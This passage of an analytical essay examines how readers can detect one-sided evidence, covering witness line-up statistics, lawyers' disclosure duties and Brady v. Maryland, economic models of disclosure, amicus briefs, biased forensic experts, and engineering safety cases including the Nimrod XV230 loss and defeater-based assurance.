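|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 79% |
| 3 | 98.4% | 98.3% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 88.0% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 97.7% | 58.5% |
| 13 | over 99.99% | 90.0% | 51.9% |

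If 1 line-up in 100 is biased, the probability that the suspect is guilty peaks when three witnesses identify him, and it never reaches 95%. In a fair line-up, ten witnesses would very rarely all pick even a guilty suspect, because each has a 48% chance of missing him. If all ten do pick him, there is an 83% chance that the line-up was biased, and witnesses' choices in a biased line-up are not evidence of guilt. Even if only 1 line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten agreeing witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

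The probability falls back towards 50%, but not below it, because identifications from a biased line-up are evidence of neither guilt nor innocence. If they were still slightly informative, the probability would fall at first but eventually rise again as more witnesses agreed. Similarly, readers who catch an author removing the noise from his evidence should usually return to roughly what they believed before reading him.

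Gunn and colleagues compare this with a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if all 23 judges found him guilty. They conclude that the rule had a sound statistical basis. The Talmud instead explains the rule by saying that a sentence must wait until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence. The calculation treats the judges' votes as independent, although the judges talked to one another. Gunn and colleagues say their curves are unlikely to be exactly right, and they acknowledge that real bias comes in degrees and that their results depend heavily on how it is distributed.

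### Evidence with no expected amount of noise

Agreement can also be reassuring. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) considers a witness whose story would clear the defendant but is so odd that it sounds invented. If a second, independent witness tells the same odd story, both become more believable. Suppose two liars each independently picked one of 1,000 equally likely stories. They would match once in 1,000 times, whereas two people who saw the same strange event would usually match. But if the witnesses had talked beforehand, they could match whether or not the story was true. The reader has to know whether anything besides the truth could have produced the agreement, and the statements alone may not show this.

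This statistical approach doesn't work for most briefs and histories. Fisher could calculate from Mendel's theory how much the counts should vary, and Gunn and colleagues knew from experiments how often witnesses fail. But no theory predicts how often a Puritan preacher should contradict a historian's thesis, or how many awkward letters an honest biographer should find in an archive. A reader who guesses that a fifth of the evidence should point the other way may be making the same mistake as the listener who assumed the wrong coin.

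Defenders of the approach can reply that readers don't always need an exact rate. Gray didn't have one when he looked for errors by Irving that went against Hitler, as a rough test for missing noise.

A critic could also try to measure the rate of contrary passages. For example, Hill's critics could have asked several historians with no stake in the argument to each pick the ten passages from Perkins that best showed what he thought about wealth, then counted how many went against Hill's thesis. If the historians typically chose four contrary passages and Hill printed one, that would be some evidence of selection. The critics would have to repeat this for each of the other preachers, since the rate for Perkins might not hold for them.

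## Legal briefs and the reliance on an opponent

A judge expects the opposing lawyer to supply the evidence that a legal brief leaves out, so she doesn't have to estimate how much contrary evidence an honest author would have included. Some people conclude that readers don't need to detect a fixed conclusion if the author declares it and an opponent has a reason to answer. A court normally hears both sides before it decides, whereas Christopher Hill's readers had to wait for a hostile reviewer.

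Relying on an opponent to supply the evidence a brief leaves out can fail if the opponent doesn't know about that evidence, can't afford to look for it, or also wants to keep it quiet. It can also fail if the judge can't tell which side is right.

### What a brief may leave out

American lawyers work under state rules that mostly follow the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Rule 3.3 forbids a lawyer to make statements to a court or offer evidence that she knows to be false. It also requires her to disclose any legal authority she knows of, such as an earlier decision, that binds the court and directly contradicts her client's position, unless the other side has already disclosed it. ABA Journal's *Lawyers have a duty to disclose adverse legal authority* describes a lawyer who finds such a decision and notices that her opponent has missed it. She may not ignore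 the decision, but she may argue that it doesn't apply to her client's case.

The duty to disclose unfavourable authority is narrow. According to the North Carolina State Bar, it covers only authority that controls the court hearing the case, so a lawyer can leave out an unfavourable lower-court ruling that doesn't bind that court. The D.C. Bar's version is narrower still, because the authority must also settle a question in the case. A lawyer who never found the decision has not broken the rule. Under the official comment, as the Nebraska Judicial Branch prints it, a lawyer also need not give "a disinterested exposition of the law".

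Lawyers have no matching general duty to volunteer facts that hurt their clients, but there are exceptions. Maryland's *Rule 19-303.3* requires a lawyer to disclose an important fact if keeping quiet would help the client commit a crime or fraud, and according to the comment on the model rule, silence sometimes amounts to misrepresentation. One likely reason for treating law and facts differently is that a court's mistake about the law can become a precedent and harm people who had no lawyer in the case. In many civil cases, the opponent can also uncover facts by asking the court to order the other side to hand over documents, as Irving's opponents did.

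Prosecutors owe the accused more than this. John Brady and a companion, Boblit, were tried separately for murder in Maryland, and both were convicted and sentenced to death. Brady admitted taking part but said that Boblit did the killing. Before Brady's trial, his lawyer asked to see Boblit's statements. TMCEC's *Brady v. Maryland* (2023), a case summary for Texas courts, records that the prosecution showed him several but withheld the one in which Boblit admitted the killing. The lawyer learned of it only after Brady had lost his appeal.

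In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the Supreme Court held that a prosecutor violates due process by suppressing favourable evidence that the accused has requested, if it matters to guilt or punishment. The rule applies "irrespective of the good faith or bad faith of the prosecution", and later decisions removed the need for a request. According to FindLaw's *Brady v. Maryland Case Summary*, Brady received a new hearing only on his sentence, because Boblit's suppressed confession could not have cleared him of the murder.

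Brady's lawyer was a motivated opponent who asked the right question, but he received only a selection of genuine documents, and nothing in them showed that another existed. The new duty to disclose helps, but the prosecutor still decides which evidence is favourable and important enough to hand over, and a defence lawyer who doesn't know a document exists can't object that it is missing.

### Reading silence as bad news

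Economists have shown that, under some conditions, a reader can learn everything an advocate knows, even if the advocate has no opponent and no duty to disclose it. Suppose a buyer sues a merchant over a shipment of grain. An inspector's certificate states what share of the grain was sound, and every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The merchant has the certificate and can show it or withhold it, but he can't alter it. The damages depend on the judge's best estimate of the sound share, so the merchant wants that estimate to be as high as possible.

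If the judge took silence to mean average grain, 0.5, every merchant with a certificate above 0.5 would show it. The silent merchants would then be those between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. Once the judge realises this, she will read silence as 0.25, which gives merchants between 0.25 and 0.5 a reason to show their certificates too. She must then lower her estimate to 0.125, and so on. In the end, only a merchant whose grain is entirely rotten gains nothing by showing his certificate. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, Milgrom's in *Good News and Bad News*, and economists call the process unravelling.

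The argument assumes that the judge knows the merchant has a certificate. Suppose instead that inspectors examine only half of all shipments, at random, and that a merchant can't prove he has no certificate. A merchant with bad news can now hide among those who have no news. Let *t* be the share that the judge assumes when a merchant says nothing. Merchants with certificates below *t* will keep quiet, so the silent group contains the half with no certificate, whose grain averages 0.5, and a further 0.5*t* whose grain averages *t*/2. For the judge's assumption to be correct on average,

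$$t = \frac{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5t \times \tfrac{t}{2}}{0.5 + 0.5t}$$

This simplifies to *t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0, which gives *t* = √2 − 1, or about 0.414. Merchants hide every certificate below 0.414, and the judge estimates the quality of a silent merchant's grain at 0.414. Her estimate is right on average but wrong for individual merchants. Grain from merchants who hide a certificate averages 0.207, half her estimate. Grain from merchants who have no certificate averages 0.5, but she underrates it because she can't tell them apart from those hiding one.

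The result changes with the chance that a merchant has a certificate.

| Chance that the merchant has a certificate | He hides any certificate below | Share of silent merchants who are hiding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.487 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.414 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.240 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.091 | 90% |

A judge who accused every silent merchant of concealment would be wrong 71% of the time when half of all merchants have certificates, and 10% of the time when nearly all do. Rules that require people to create records therefore make omissions easier to interpret, even if nobody has to show the records to the court. If the law required an inspection of every shipment, for example, a merchant could hardly claim to have no certificate.

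Even then, the judge has to know what the merchant wants and what his certificate might have shown, and she has to follow the reasoning through. Experiments on disclosure have found that real readers are often less sceptical than that requires.

### What an opponent adds

The buyer wants the judge's estimate to be low. If he and the merchant both always have the certificate, the judge doesn't need to infer anything from silence. Whatever figure she starts with, the merchant will correct it if it is too low, and the buyer will if it is too high.

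Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition of this kind brings out all the relevant information. They found that a sophisticated decision-maker who knows enough about the subject and the parties' interests may not need competition, as in the unravelling argument. If she is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is not generally sufficient. But when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or remove her need for knowledge and sophistication.

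A lawsuit guarantees opposed interests only on the points in dispute. If the merchant and the buyer had both evaded import duty on the grain, they would argue about its quality and neither would mention the duty.

Access to the evidence matters as much as having an opponent. Suppose that each side independently has a 50% chance of holding a copy of the certificate. The sides are then symmetric, so the judge should read silence as 0.5. The merchant shows any certificate above that, and the buyer shows any below it. The court sees the certificate 50% of the time, compared with 29% when only the merchant could have it. But at least one side has it 75% of the time. In a third of those cases the court doesn't see it, because the only side that has it is the one it would hurt.

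If the buyer has a 10% chance of having a copy, the court sees the certificate 33% of the time. When neither side produces it, a sceptical judge should estimate 0.427, almost the same as if the merchant had no opponent. A judge who assumes that the two sides are evenly matched will estimate 0.5 instead, which favours the merchant even though she has heard from both sides.

### Two advocates or one investigator

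A court could avoid the problem of missing documents by appointing a neutral investigator with access to both sides' files. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argue in *Advocates* that this might produce less evidence. Their argument concerns people whose employer often can't observe how hard they searched, so their pay or reputation depends on the resulting decision.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the difficulty. There may be one fact that favours the buyer and another that favours the merchant. Each exists half the time, and looking for either takes a day. The judge rules for a side if only that side has a supporting fact, and otherwise splits the damages. An investigator who looks for one fact has a 50% chance of finding it and getting a clear ruling. If he looks for both, he has a 25% chance of finding only the buyer's fact and a 25% chance of finding only the merchant's,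 so the second day's work leaves his chance of a clear ruling at 50%. Rewarding split decisions doesn't help either, because he can get one without looking for any facts.

An advocate who earns a fee only when her own side wins does not have this problem. If the other advocate is also searching, looking for the fact that supports her side raises her chance of winning from zero to 25%, so a fee of a little more than four days' wages makes a day's search worthwhile. The same is true of the other advocate, so they look for both facts.

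*Partisan Advocates* concludes that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones, even when contracts can reward the information an agent provides instead of the ruling. These results are about how much evidence people will gather when the work is burdensome and hard to observe. They don't imply that an advocate will hand over an unfavourable fact she finds. A salaried investigator who cares about the truth may also search on both sides without any bonus.

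### Facts that nobody answers

Courts sometimes rely on facts that only one side can check. *The Trouble with Amicus Facts* (Larsen, 2014) describes an example from *Nken v. Holder*, a Supreme Court case about whether the government could deport someone while his appeal was pending. The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government there, told the justices that the government had a "policy and practice" of helping deported people return if they later won. Chief Justice Roberts cited this in ruling that deportation was not an irreparable injury.

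The claim surprised immigration lawyers, some of whose clients had won their appeals and still could not return. They requested the records behind it under the Freedom of Information Act. After a court ordered the Solicitor General's office to release internal emails, the office conceded in a letter to the Supreme Court that there was no such uniform practice. By then lower courts had already changed their own rulings to follow the decision. The opposing lawyers in *Nken* had good reason to challenge the claim but did not have the emails.

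Larsen is mainly concerned with amicus curiae ("friend of the court") briefs, which people and organisations who are not parties to a case submit to influence its outcome. Many of these briefs contain general facts about the world, such as the effect of violent video games on children. Lawyers file the briefs after the trial record has closed, so nobody has cross-examined a witness about those facts. She contrasts them with the psychological studies of segregation in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 school segregation case, which had already been part of the lower-court proceedings.

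Larsen found 606 citations to amicus briefs in Supreme Court opinions from 2008 to 2013, and 124 of them supported a factual claim of this kind. A party to the case contested the claim in only 35 of the 124, and another amicus did so in 33. In 76, the justice cited only the brief and no study or other source behind it. Larsen counted 97 claims that helped to answer a question the justice had to resolve. That judgement is subjective, but the most cautious of her three readers still counted 75.

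Larsen's figures show that justices often rely on facts that neither party has tested, but they don't quite support her statement that the adversarial system is "catching virtually nothing". She counted only claims that justices had cited, so if an opponent's reply persuaded them to ignore a claim, that claim would not appear among the 124. She also didn't measure how many of the uncontested claims were false, and some parties may have stayed silent because they had no good answer.

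Parties can also have tactical reasons for not replying. Attacking a doubtful brief may draw attention to it, and it uses some of a lawyer's limited word count. The number of briefs makes it harder still to reply. In *Testimony Presidential Commission on the Supreme Court*, Larsen says that the Supreme Court received about one amicus brief per case in the 1950s, whereas *Obergefell*, the 2015 same-sex marriage case, attracted 147. The briefs are not all independent, either. *The Amicus Machine* (Larsen and Devins, 2016) describes how specialist Supreme Court lawyers recruit the groups they want and coordinate what they say.

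A case about imported textbooks, *Kirtsaeng v. John Wiley & Sons*, shows how little the justices may know about a fact's origin. Justice Breyer cited a brief from the American Library Association for the claim that American libraries hold at least 200 million books published abroad. The brief took the figure from a blog post written in June 2010, less than a year after the trial court's decision. The blogger, who worked for a library cooperative, began by saying that somebody had recently asked the cooperative for an estimate, but didn't say who. Larsen accepts that the timing may be a coincidence and that research done for a lawsuit can be sound. But if the blogger had testified as an expert witness at trial, a lawyer could have asked him who wanted the number and how he calculated it.

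Amicus briefs don't always make their authors' commitments obvious. The American College of Pediatricians is a socially conservative group that doctors founded to oppose adoption by gay couples. The similarly named American Academy of Pediatrics supports such adoptions. A judge who knows only the names can't tell that the groups disagree or which one represents more doctors.

A judge who hears from both sides may still not know which brief to believe, because she is trained in law and the experts may disagree about what is normal in their own field. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), a sex-discrimination case, the sociologist William Bielby gave evidence for the employees. The American Sociological Association, of which he was a former president, told the Supreme Court that sociologists commonly used his methods. John Monahan, who helped invent the type of analysis Bielby said he was using, thought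 Bielby had misapplied it, while other scholars defended him.

### Law-office history

Kelly (1965) describes a similar problem with historical evidence in *Clio and the Court*. He uses "law-office history" to mean choosing evidence that favours a position and disregarding evidence against it. Sherry (1997) credits him with coining the phrase.

The constitutional historian Alfred Kelly had done this kind of work himself. In 1953 the Supreme Court asked the parties in *Brown* whether the people who adopted the Fourteenth Amendment in the 1860s had understood it to abolish school segregation. Kelly helped the lawyers for the NAACP, the civil rights organisation behind the case, prepare their answer. He later admitted that they had emphasised the helpful facts and quietly ignored others, though he said they had not lied.

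The lawyers had selected evidence to support a conclusion they could not have changed. A historian had taken part, but he was writing for a client, and everyone knew which side the brief supported. As the theory predicts, the lawyers defending segregation presented the opposite history. In its 1954 decision the court called the historical evidence inconclusive, which was a reasonable response to two one-sided histories. It relied instead on the importance of education and the harm that segregation did to children.

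Kelly's article was mainly an attack on the Supreme Court. Richards, who reassesses it in a work also titled *Clio and the Court*, says Kelly accused the justices of manipulating historical evidence for political purposes. If Kelly was right, the court's opinions were more misleading than the NAACP's brief, because readers know a brief argues for one side but expect a judge to have weighed both. Opposing lawyers can also reply to a brief before the court rules. A dissenting judge can answer the court's opinion in the same case, but the losing lawyers normally can't, because the case is over by the time they see it.

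### Experts and the side that hired them

Haack pointed out that lawyers tend to choose experts who already hold a helpful view. This makes it hard to tell from real trials whether working for one side also changes an expert's judgement. The psychologist Daniel Murrie designed an experiment to get around this problem, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*.

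In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The experts scored each offender on two widely used risk assessment instruments. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who thought they were working for the defence.

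The largest gap between the two groups' averages was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defense expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the hiring side made no difference.

A reader with one expert's report could hardly detect this bias. Suppose it raises the scores of the prosecution's experts by half the gap between the two sides. A biased expert is then only 1.4 times as likely as an unbiased one to give a score one standard deviation above the unbiased average. Experts with no stake in a case often disagree by that much. Murrie and his colleagues could detect the bias because they gave many experts the same files and controlled which side each one believed had hired them.

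An opposing expert might cancel the effect, since the judge can take the midpoint of the two scores. But this works only if both sides have an expert and the two err by the same amount in opposite directions. Suppose the prosecution can afford to consult five experts and calls only the one who gives the offender the highest score, while the defence can afford one. Even if all six are unbiased, the prosecution's witness will on average score the offender about 1.16 standard deviations too high. The defence's witness will on average be correct, so the midpoint will on average be about 0.58 standard deviations too high.

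The experts may not know that they are leaning to one side. Murrie and Boccaccini later sent the participants their scores so that they could compare themselves with others. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the participants still didn't think the side that hired them had influenced them. A lawyer declares her side, so a judge can allow for it, but these experts would have told a court in good faith that they were neutral.

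## Safety cases and the duty to conclude that a system is safe

A judge who hears a biased forensic expert can often hear another from the opposing side, but engineers who write a safety case seldom face an opposing expert. Their readers are regulators, customers and paid advisers, some of whom also want the system in service.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) explains the form using the example of an insulin pump. The safety case begins with the claim that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. Its writers then specify the model, what counts as routine use and what "adequately safe" requires, which here is that the risk from every hazard be as low as reasonably practicable.

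The argument depends on the *hazard log*, the developers' list of ways the pump could hurt somebody. The log has three entries: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The writers make a separate claim about each hazard and divide it into smaller claims until they can support every one with evidence. For infection, the evidence might be a laboratory test of whether the parts stay sterile. Engineers often use a set of symbols called Goal Structuring Notation to draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

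If the pump can harm patients in a fourth way that isn't in the log, it may be dangerous even when all three claims are true.

Safety case writers know from the start what their main claim will be. Hawkins says they should state it to find out whether it holds, much as an experimenter states a hypothesis. But official definitions leave little room for any conclusion except that the system is safe. The British military's manual on aircraft safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, defines a safety case as "a structured and convincing argument that the air system is safe to operate".

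A team that must conclude its system is safe can still use evidence to change the system. Suppose one team discovers that a drug pump can deliver ten times the right dose, redesigns it and reports that it is adequately safe. Another team makes the same discovery, changes nothing and reports the same conclusion. Only the first team used the evidence to decide which pump to call safe. A reader can look for this difference by checking whether the analysis led to changes in the design, the instructions or the limits on use.

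The other team wrote what Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, calls an "apologetic safety case", in which the writers explain a fault away because a redesign would cost too much or cause political trouble. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer and later judge who investigated the Nimrod crash, recommends Kelly's list of such traps to engineers in the nuclear industry.

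### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force aircraft Nimrod XV230 was on a routine mission over Helmand Province in Afghanistan. Shortly after refuelling in flight, it caught fire and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009. It made 90 recommendations, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

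Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the review's executive summary. Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and touched a hot duct low in the fuselage, where the pipes could reach 400 degrees. The crew could not reach that part of the aircraft, and it had no automatic fire-extinguishing system. The danger had built up over twenty years. The original manufacturer fitted the duct in about 1969, and British Aerospace added another hot duct in about 1979 and permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989.

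The Nimrod's safety case should have caught this. Work on it began in April 2001, before regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. The work ended in March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *normalisation of deviance*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. The defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

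BAE Systems listed the danger from the duct as Hazard 73 but never properly assessed it, and left it marked "Open" and "Unclassified". The company left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, many of them with only a vague recommendation for further work. At handover meetings in 2004, it gave the ministry and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the job, and deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards remained open.

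Haddon-Cave recalled that the parties signed off the supposedly complete case during a PowerPoint presentation. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The ministry's team, which had not read them carefully either, then had to judge the outstanding hazards itself, and it rated Hazard 73 "Tolerable".

In November 2004, before the safety case was complete, the hot duct added by British Aerospace ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* says that nobody considered what the rupture implied for the rest of the fleet or for the safety case.

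Haddon-Cave blamed much of the failure on a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this saw the safety case as paperwork. They collected old design documents to show that the aircraft was safe, which Haddon-Cave compared to archaeology, instead of looking for ways it might be unsafe.

A long record without a catastrophe is evidence of safety, but weaker than it sounds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a design flaw gives a fleet a 2% chance of a catastrophic fire each year. The chance of 30 years without one is

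$$0.98^{30} \approx 0.55$$

A clean record is then only about 1.8 times as likely without the flaw as with it. Someone who initially thought a flaw was as likely as not should still put the chance of one at 35%. The permanent refuelling equipment had been there for only about 16 of those years, and 16 clean years would leave the chance of a flaw in that equipment at 42%.

### What a reviewer could have seen

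The most obvious sign was that BAE Systems' own reports declared the aircraft safe while 40% of its hazards were still open. The company can't have based that verdict on the analysis of those hazards, because nobody had finished it. Someone trying to find out whether the aircraft was safe might well leave many hazards open in a draft, but it is hard to see why they would present the work as complete.

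Histories and briefs rarely contain a sign like this. Hill never had to list every passage in Perkins that bore on his thesis and mark which ones he had dealt with. A hazard log is such a list, so a reader can count what the authors left undone without searching an archive. The log can be incomplete, though, and an author who wanted to hide Hazard 73 could have left it out.

The change from "Open" to "Tolerable" was another sign, at least to someone who had both BAE Systems' reports and the ministry's later ratings. That reader could have asked what new test, calculation or repair justified the change, just as a reader of Irving's 1977 and 1991 editions could ask why the later one no longer mentioned the murder of the Jews of Rome. Someone who saw only the final rating would have had less reason to ask.

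A reviewer might also have noticed that none of the crews or engineers at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, took part in the safety case. Very few of them even knew it existed. Sir Clive Loader, the head of RAF Air Command, pointed out that they know most about how the aircraft really flies and have the greatest personal interest in its safety. The case also failed to address the lack of fire protection around the duct, where fuel was close to intense heat.

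None of these signs distinguishes a fixed conclusion from bad work very well. Parallel Project Training's reprint blames "incompetence, complacency, and cynicism", and incompetence alone could explain many of them. A skilled advocate would hardly have left the fatal hazard marked "Open" in the log. BAE Systems concealed the gaps mainly in the meetings, which worked because the other parties relied on the meetings instead of the reports. But the belief that the aircraft was safe anyway persisted even after a duct ruptured, and that comes close to a conclusion that no finding would have changed.

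The distinction mattered little to a reviewer deciding whether the Nimrod should fly, because the open hazards were reason enough to reject the safety case, whatever its authors' state of mind.

Reviewers of other safety cases had missed such things for years. A former railway inspector, Major Holden, told the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Haddon-Cave found the same habit among military auditors, who checked whether people had followed the process.

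### Does the form cause the bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the trouble begins when engineers are asked to show that a system is safe. As Hawkins summarises her objection, presuming that the system is safe encourages confirmation bias. She also objects to safety cases written after the design is finished, when a serious problem would be expensive to fix and the pressure to show that the system is safe is greatest. In her view, analysts should try to show that the system is *unsafe*.

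The likelihood ratio shows why this could help. Suppose that engineers looking for signs of safety will find some in every safe system and in 95% of unsafe ones. Finding such signs favours safety by a ratio of only 1.05. Now suppose that engineers looking for a serious flaw will find one in 80% of unsafe systems and never in a safe one. If they find nothing, the ratio is 1 to 0.2, or 5.

The value of finding nothing depends on how hard the analysts look. If a half-hearted search would expose only 10% of unsafe systems, finding nothing gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 in favour of safety, yet the analysts can describe that search in much the same words as a thorough one. Leveson's remedy therefore makes honest work more informative, but readers still have to find out whether the analysts did it.

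In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some of the criticisms as resting on false premises, such as the belief that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. All three work at the University of York, where researchers did much to develop safety cases, so they are conceding a risk in a method they have reason to defend.

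They also concede that there is little evidence on whether safety cases make anything safer. The main review of the subject relied on published literature and on interviews in which practitioners described their own experience. Accounts of successful projects are little more than detailed anecdotes. A proper trial would have to develop the same system twice, once with a safety case and once without, which few companies would pay for. Habli and colleagues add that evidence is similarly lacking for most other safety activities. The useful question, they say, is whether safety cases work better than alternatives such as detailed rules that tell engineers exactly what to do, but nobody seems to know that either.

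Others have rejected the charge of bias altogether. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, argues that an assessor judges the same kind of documents whether or not the rules call them a safety case, so any psychological effect should be equally strong under either set of rules. Another message with the same title objects that confirmation bias originally referred more narrowly to a person acting on a belief, seeing the world in light of it and becoming more convinced.

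The argument about assessors is reasonable, but Leveson's objection also applies to the people who write the documents. If engineers told to show that a system is safe gather different facts from engineers told to show that it is unsafe, their instructions will have shaped the evidence before the assessor sees it.

Haddon-Cave shares much of Leveson's diagnosis. He complained that safety cases tend to give the answer the customer or designer wants, and he warned that a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation can become a self-fulfilling prophecy because its top box contains the claim that the system is safe. But he called safety cases invaluable when properly used. He wanted the military to rename them "Risk Cases", write them itself instead of paying contractors, and give front-line crews a major part in the work. The new name would probably do little by itself, but involving the crews might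 do more, because they would be aboard if the case were wrong.

### The same product, examined the other way round

*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports an experiment on whether the notation engineers use to set out a safety argument changes its structure. Chris Hobbs, an engineer who worked for the software company BlackBerry QNX, later cited this work as only "some evidence" that Goal Structuring Notation leads to confirmation bias.

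*Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) describes a company that prepared six safety cases for its operating system between 2010 and 2016, all of which satisfied the outside auditors. For the 2018 certification, the company asked its engineers to argue that the system was unsafe, then tried to eliminate each of their doubts. Most of the doubts were unfounded, but the company found more than twenty problems that it had missed in the earlier cases.

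One concerned a rule that programmers must run an automatic check on any new code and publish the results when they submit it for review. In earlier years, the safety team had asked whether programmers followed the rule. The programmers said yes, and an audit of randomly chosen reviews supported this. In 2018 the team asked whether anyone could think of a time when someone had *not* followed it. Some programmers then said that authors didn't always publish new results when they revised code at a reviewer's request. This had worried them for some time, but it had never seemed serious enough to report.

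The programmers' worry had been in the evidence pool all along. Like the people in the study by Perkins and colleagues, they could give reasons against their own side as soon as somebody asked. The audit's failure is not very surprising either. If a hypothetical 5% of reviews had broken the rule, an auditor who checked 20 at random would have had a 36% chance of finding no violation, even if he knew exactly what to look for.

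The team also found that the regular bulletin about safety-related bugs did not always reach customers on time, and that tests meant to imitate random hardware errors were not truly representative of the errors that occur in use. Some of the twenty-odd problems were trivial, but others took so long to fix that the company sent its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, thirteen formal requests, each admitting a problem and setting out a plan to solve it.

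This is one company's account of its own success, with no comparison group. A seventh safety case prepared in the old way might have found some of the same problems, if only because more people had looked. Some of the problems may also have arisen since 2016. Still, the programmer's story is hard to explain without the change of question, because the company had asked about that rule before.

The six earlier cases suggest that bias is hard to detect. Hobbs says that nobody had meant to mislead, and professional auditors had approved all six. The missing facts were known to programmers whom the auditors had no reason to doubt.

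### Adding defeaters to the pump

Doubts like those QNX collected are called *defeaters*. A defeater is a recorded reason why a claim in a safety case, the evidence for it, or the step from the evidence to the claim might fail. Hawkins adds five defeaters to the safety case for the insulin pump.

| Defeater | The developers' response |
|---|---|
| Earlier pumps caused allergic reactions, which the hazard log doesn't mention | Add the hazard to the log and a new claim about it to the argument |
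| The log may omit other hazards | Show that qualified people searched for hazards rigorously, and have users report new ones |
| The design document may not match the pump that the factory makes | Show how engineers wrote and checked the document |
| Users may modify the pump | Cite tests which indicate that nobody can tamper with it |
| Users may not follow the instructions | Train them and check how they use the pump |

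The defeater about allergic reactions makes the clearest difference to the argument. Before anyone raised it, a reader could have found good evidence for all three claims about hazards and accepted that the pump was safe. Now the argument has a fourth claim, which the developers must support with evidence about the pump's materials. Until they do, the defeater remains a threat, because recording it in the log doesn't protect patients.

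The response to the concern that other hazards were missed is weaker. It relies on the quality of the search and the qualifications of the people who did it. A similar defence could have been made of the Nimrod's safety case, since the manufacturer had written much of it and an independent adviser had signed it off. Asking users to report new hazards is more useful, but their reports may come only after a patient has been hurt.

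Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby built their method, Assurance 2.0, partly around defeaters. They tell developers to search vigorously for defeaters to guard against confirmation bias, and to record each one with its resolution so that reviewers can see what the developers considered (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022). Developers can resolve a defeater by showing that it is mistaken, or by changing the system or the argument until it no longer applies.

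Assurance 2.0 also allows for a *countercase*, a complete argument that the main claim is false. For the pump, the developers would try to prove that it is not adequately safe for routine use. They might start from the allergic reactions and then look for a patient who is likely to misread the instructions. This is close to what Leveson asked for, although the developers still write the countercase and decide when they have refuted it.

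### Can an author select the objections too?

Hawkins wants the developers to raise the challenges themselves, before an independent reviewer sees the case. He fears that developers who leave this to reviewers will think only about the evidence in their favour. He also says that a record of challenges and answers shows the reader that the developers have countered confirmation bias.

It shows this only if the developers did not choose the challenges for being easy to answer. Suppose there are 20 serious objections to the pump, of which the developers can answer 16. An inquirer picks 10 of the 20 at random to discuss in the safety case. The probability that she can answer all 10 is

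$$\frac{\binom{16}{10}}{\binom{20}{10}} = \frac{8{,}008}{184{,}756} \approx 0.043$$

An advocate can always pick ten objections from the 16 easy ones. A list of ten answered objections would then be evidence that an advocate chose them, with a likelihood ratio of about 23.

But a real inquirer would redesign the pump until she could answer all 20 objections, because she would not publish a case with serious ones outstanding. Her list would then also contain only answered objections, so the ratio falls to 1. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing about how the authors worked from the fact that a finished safety case answers every objection.

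The kind of answer is more informative, because someone who picks objections for show would usually avoid ones that force the developers to change the pump, add a warning or delay the launch. For this reason, QNX's thirteen admissions to its certifier are fairly good evidence of a real search. They are not conclusive, since an advocate can concede a few small faults to look candid, just as the advocate in the coin example can include a tail.

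An objection that the developers describe plainly and leave unresolved is also informative. So is one that outsiders probably wouldn't think of, such as the programmers' habit with revised code.

Hawkins notes that the full record of challenges would soon overwhelm the main argument, so he suggests keeping it in a separate view that readers see only if they switch it on. This suits a reader who wants to understand the pump, but a reviewer who wants to know how the authors reached their conclusion should ask for that view first, along with the dates they raised and closed each challenge.

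Hawkins has demonstrated the method only on this simplified pump, and says independent developers need to test it on more complex systems. Nobody yet knows whether teams that use it find more faults or only write longer lists.

### Approvals at ten to five on a Friday

Some signs appear only when a reviewer looks at the records behind the evidence. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, imagine that one engineer wrote ten test reports and one colleague approved them all between 16:50 and 17:00 on a Friday. Each report might look fine to someone who read only that one.

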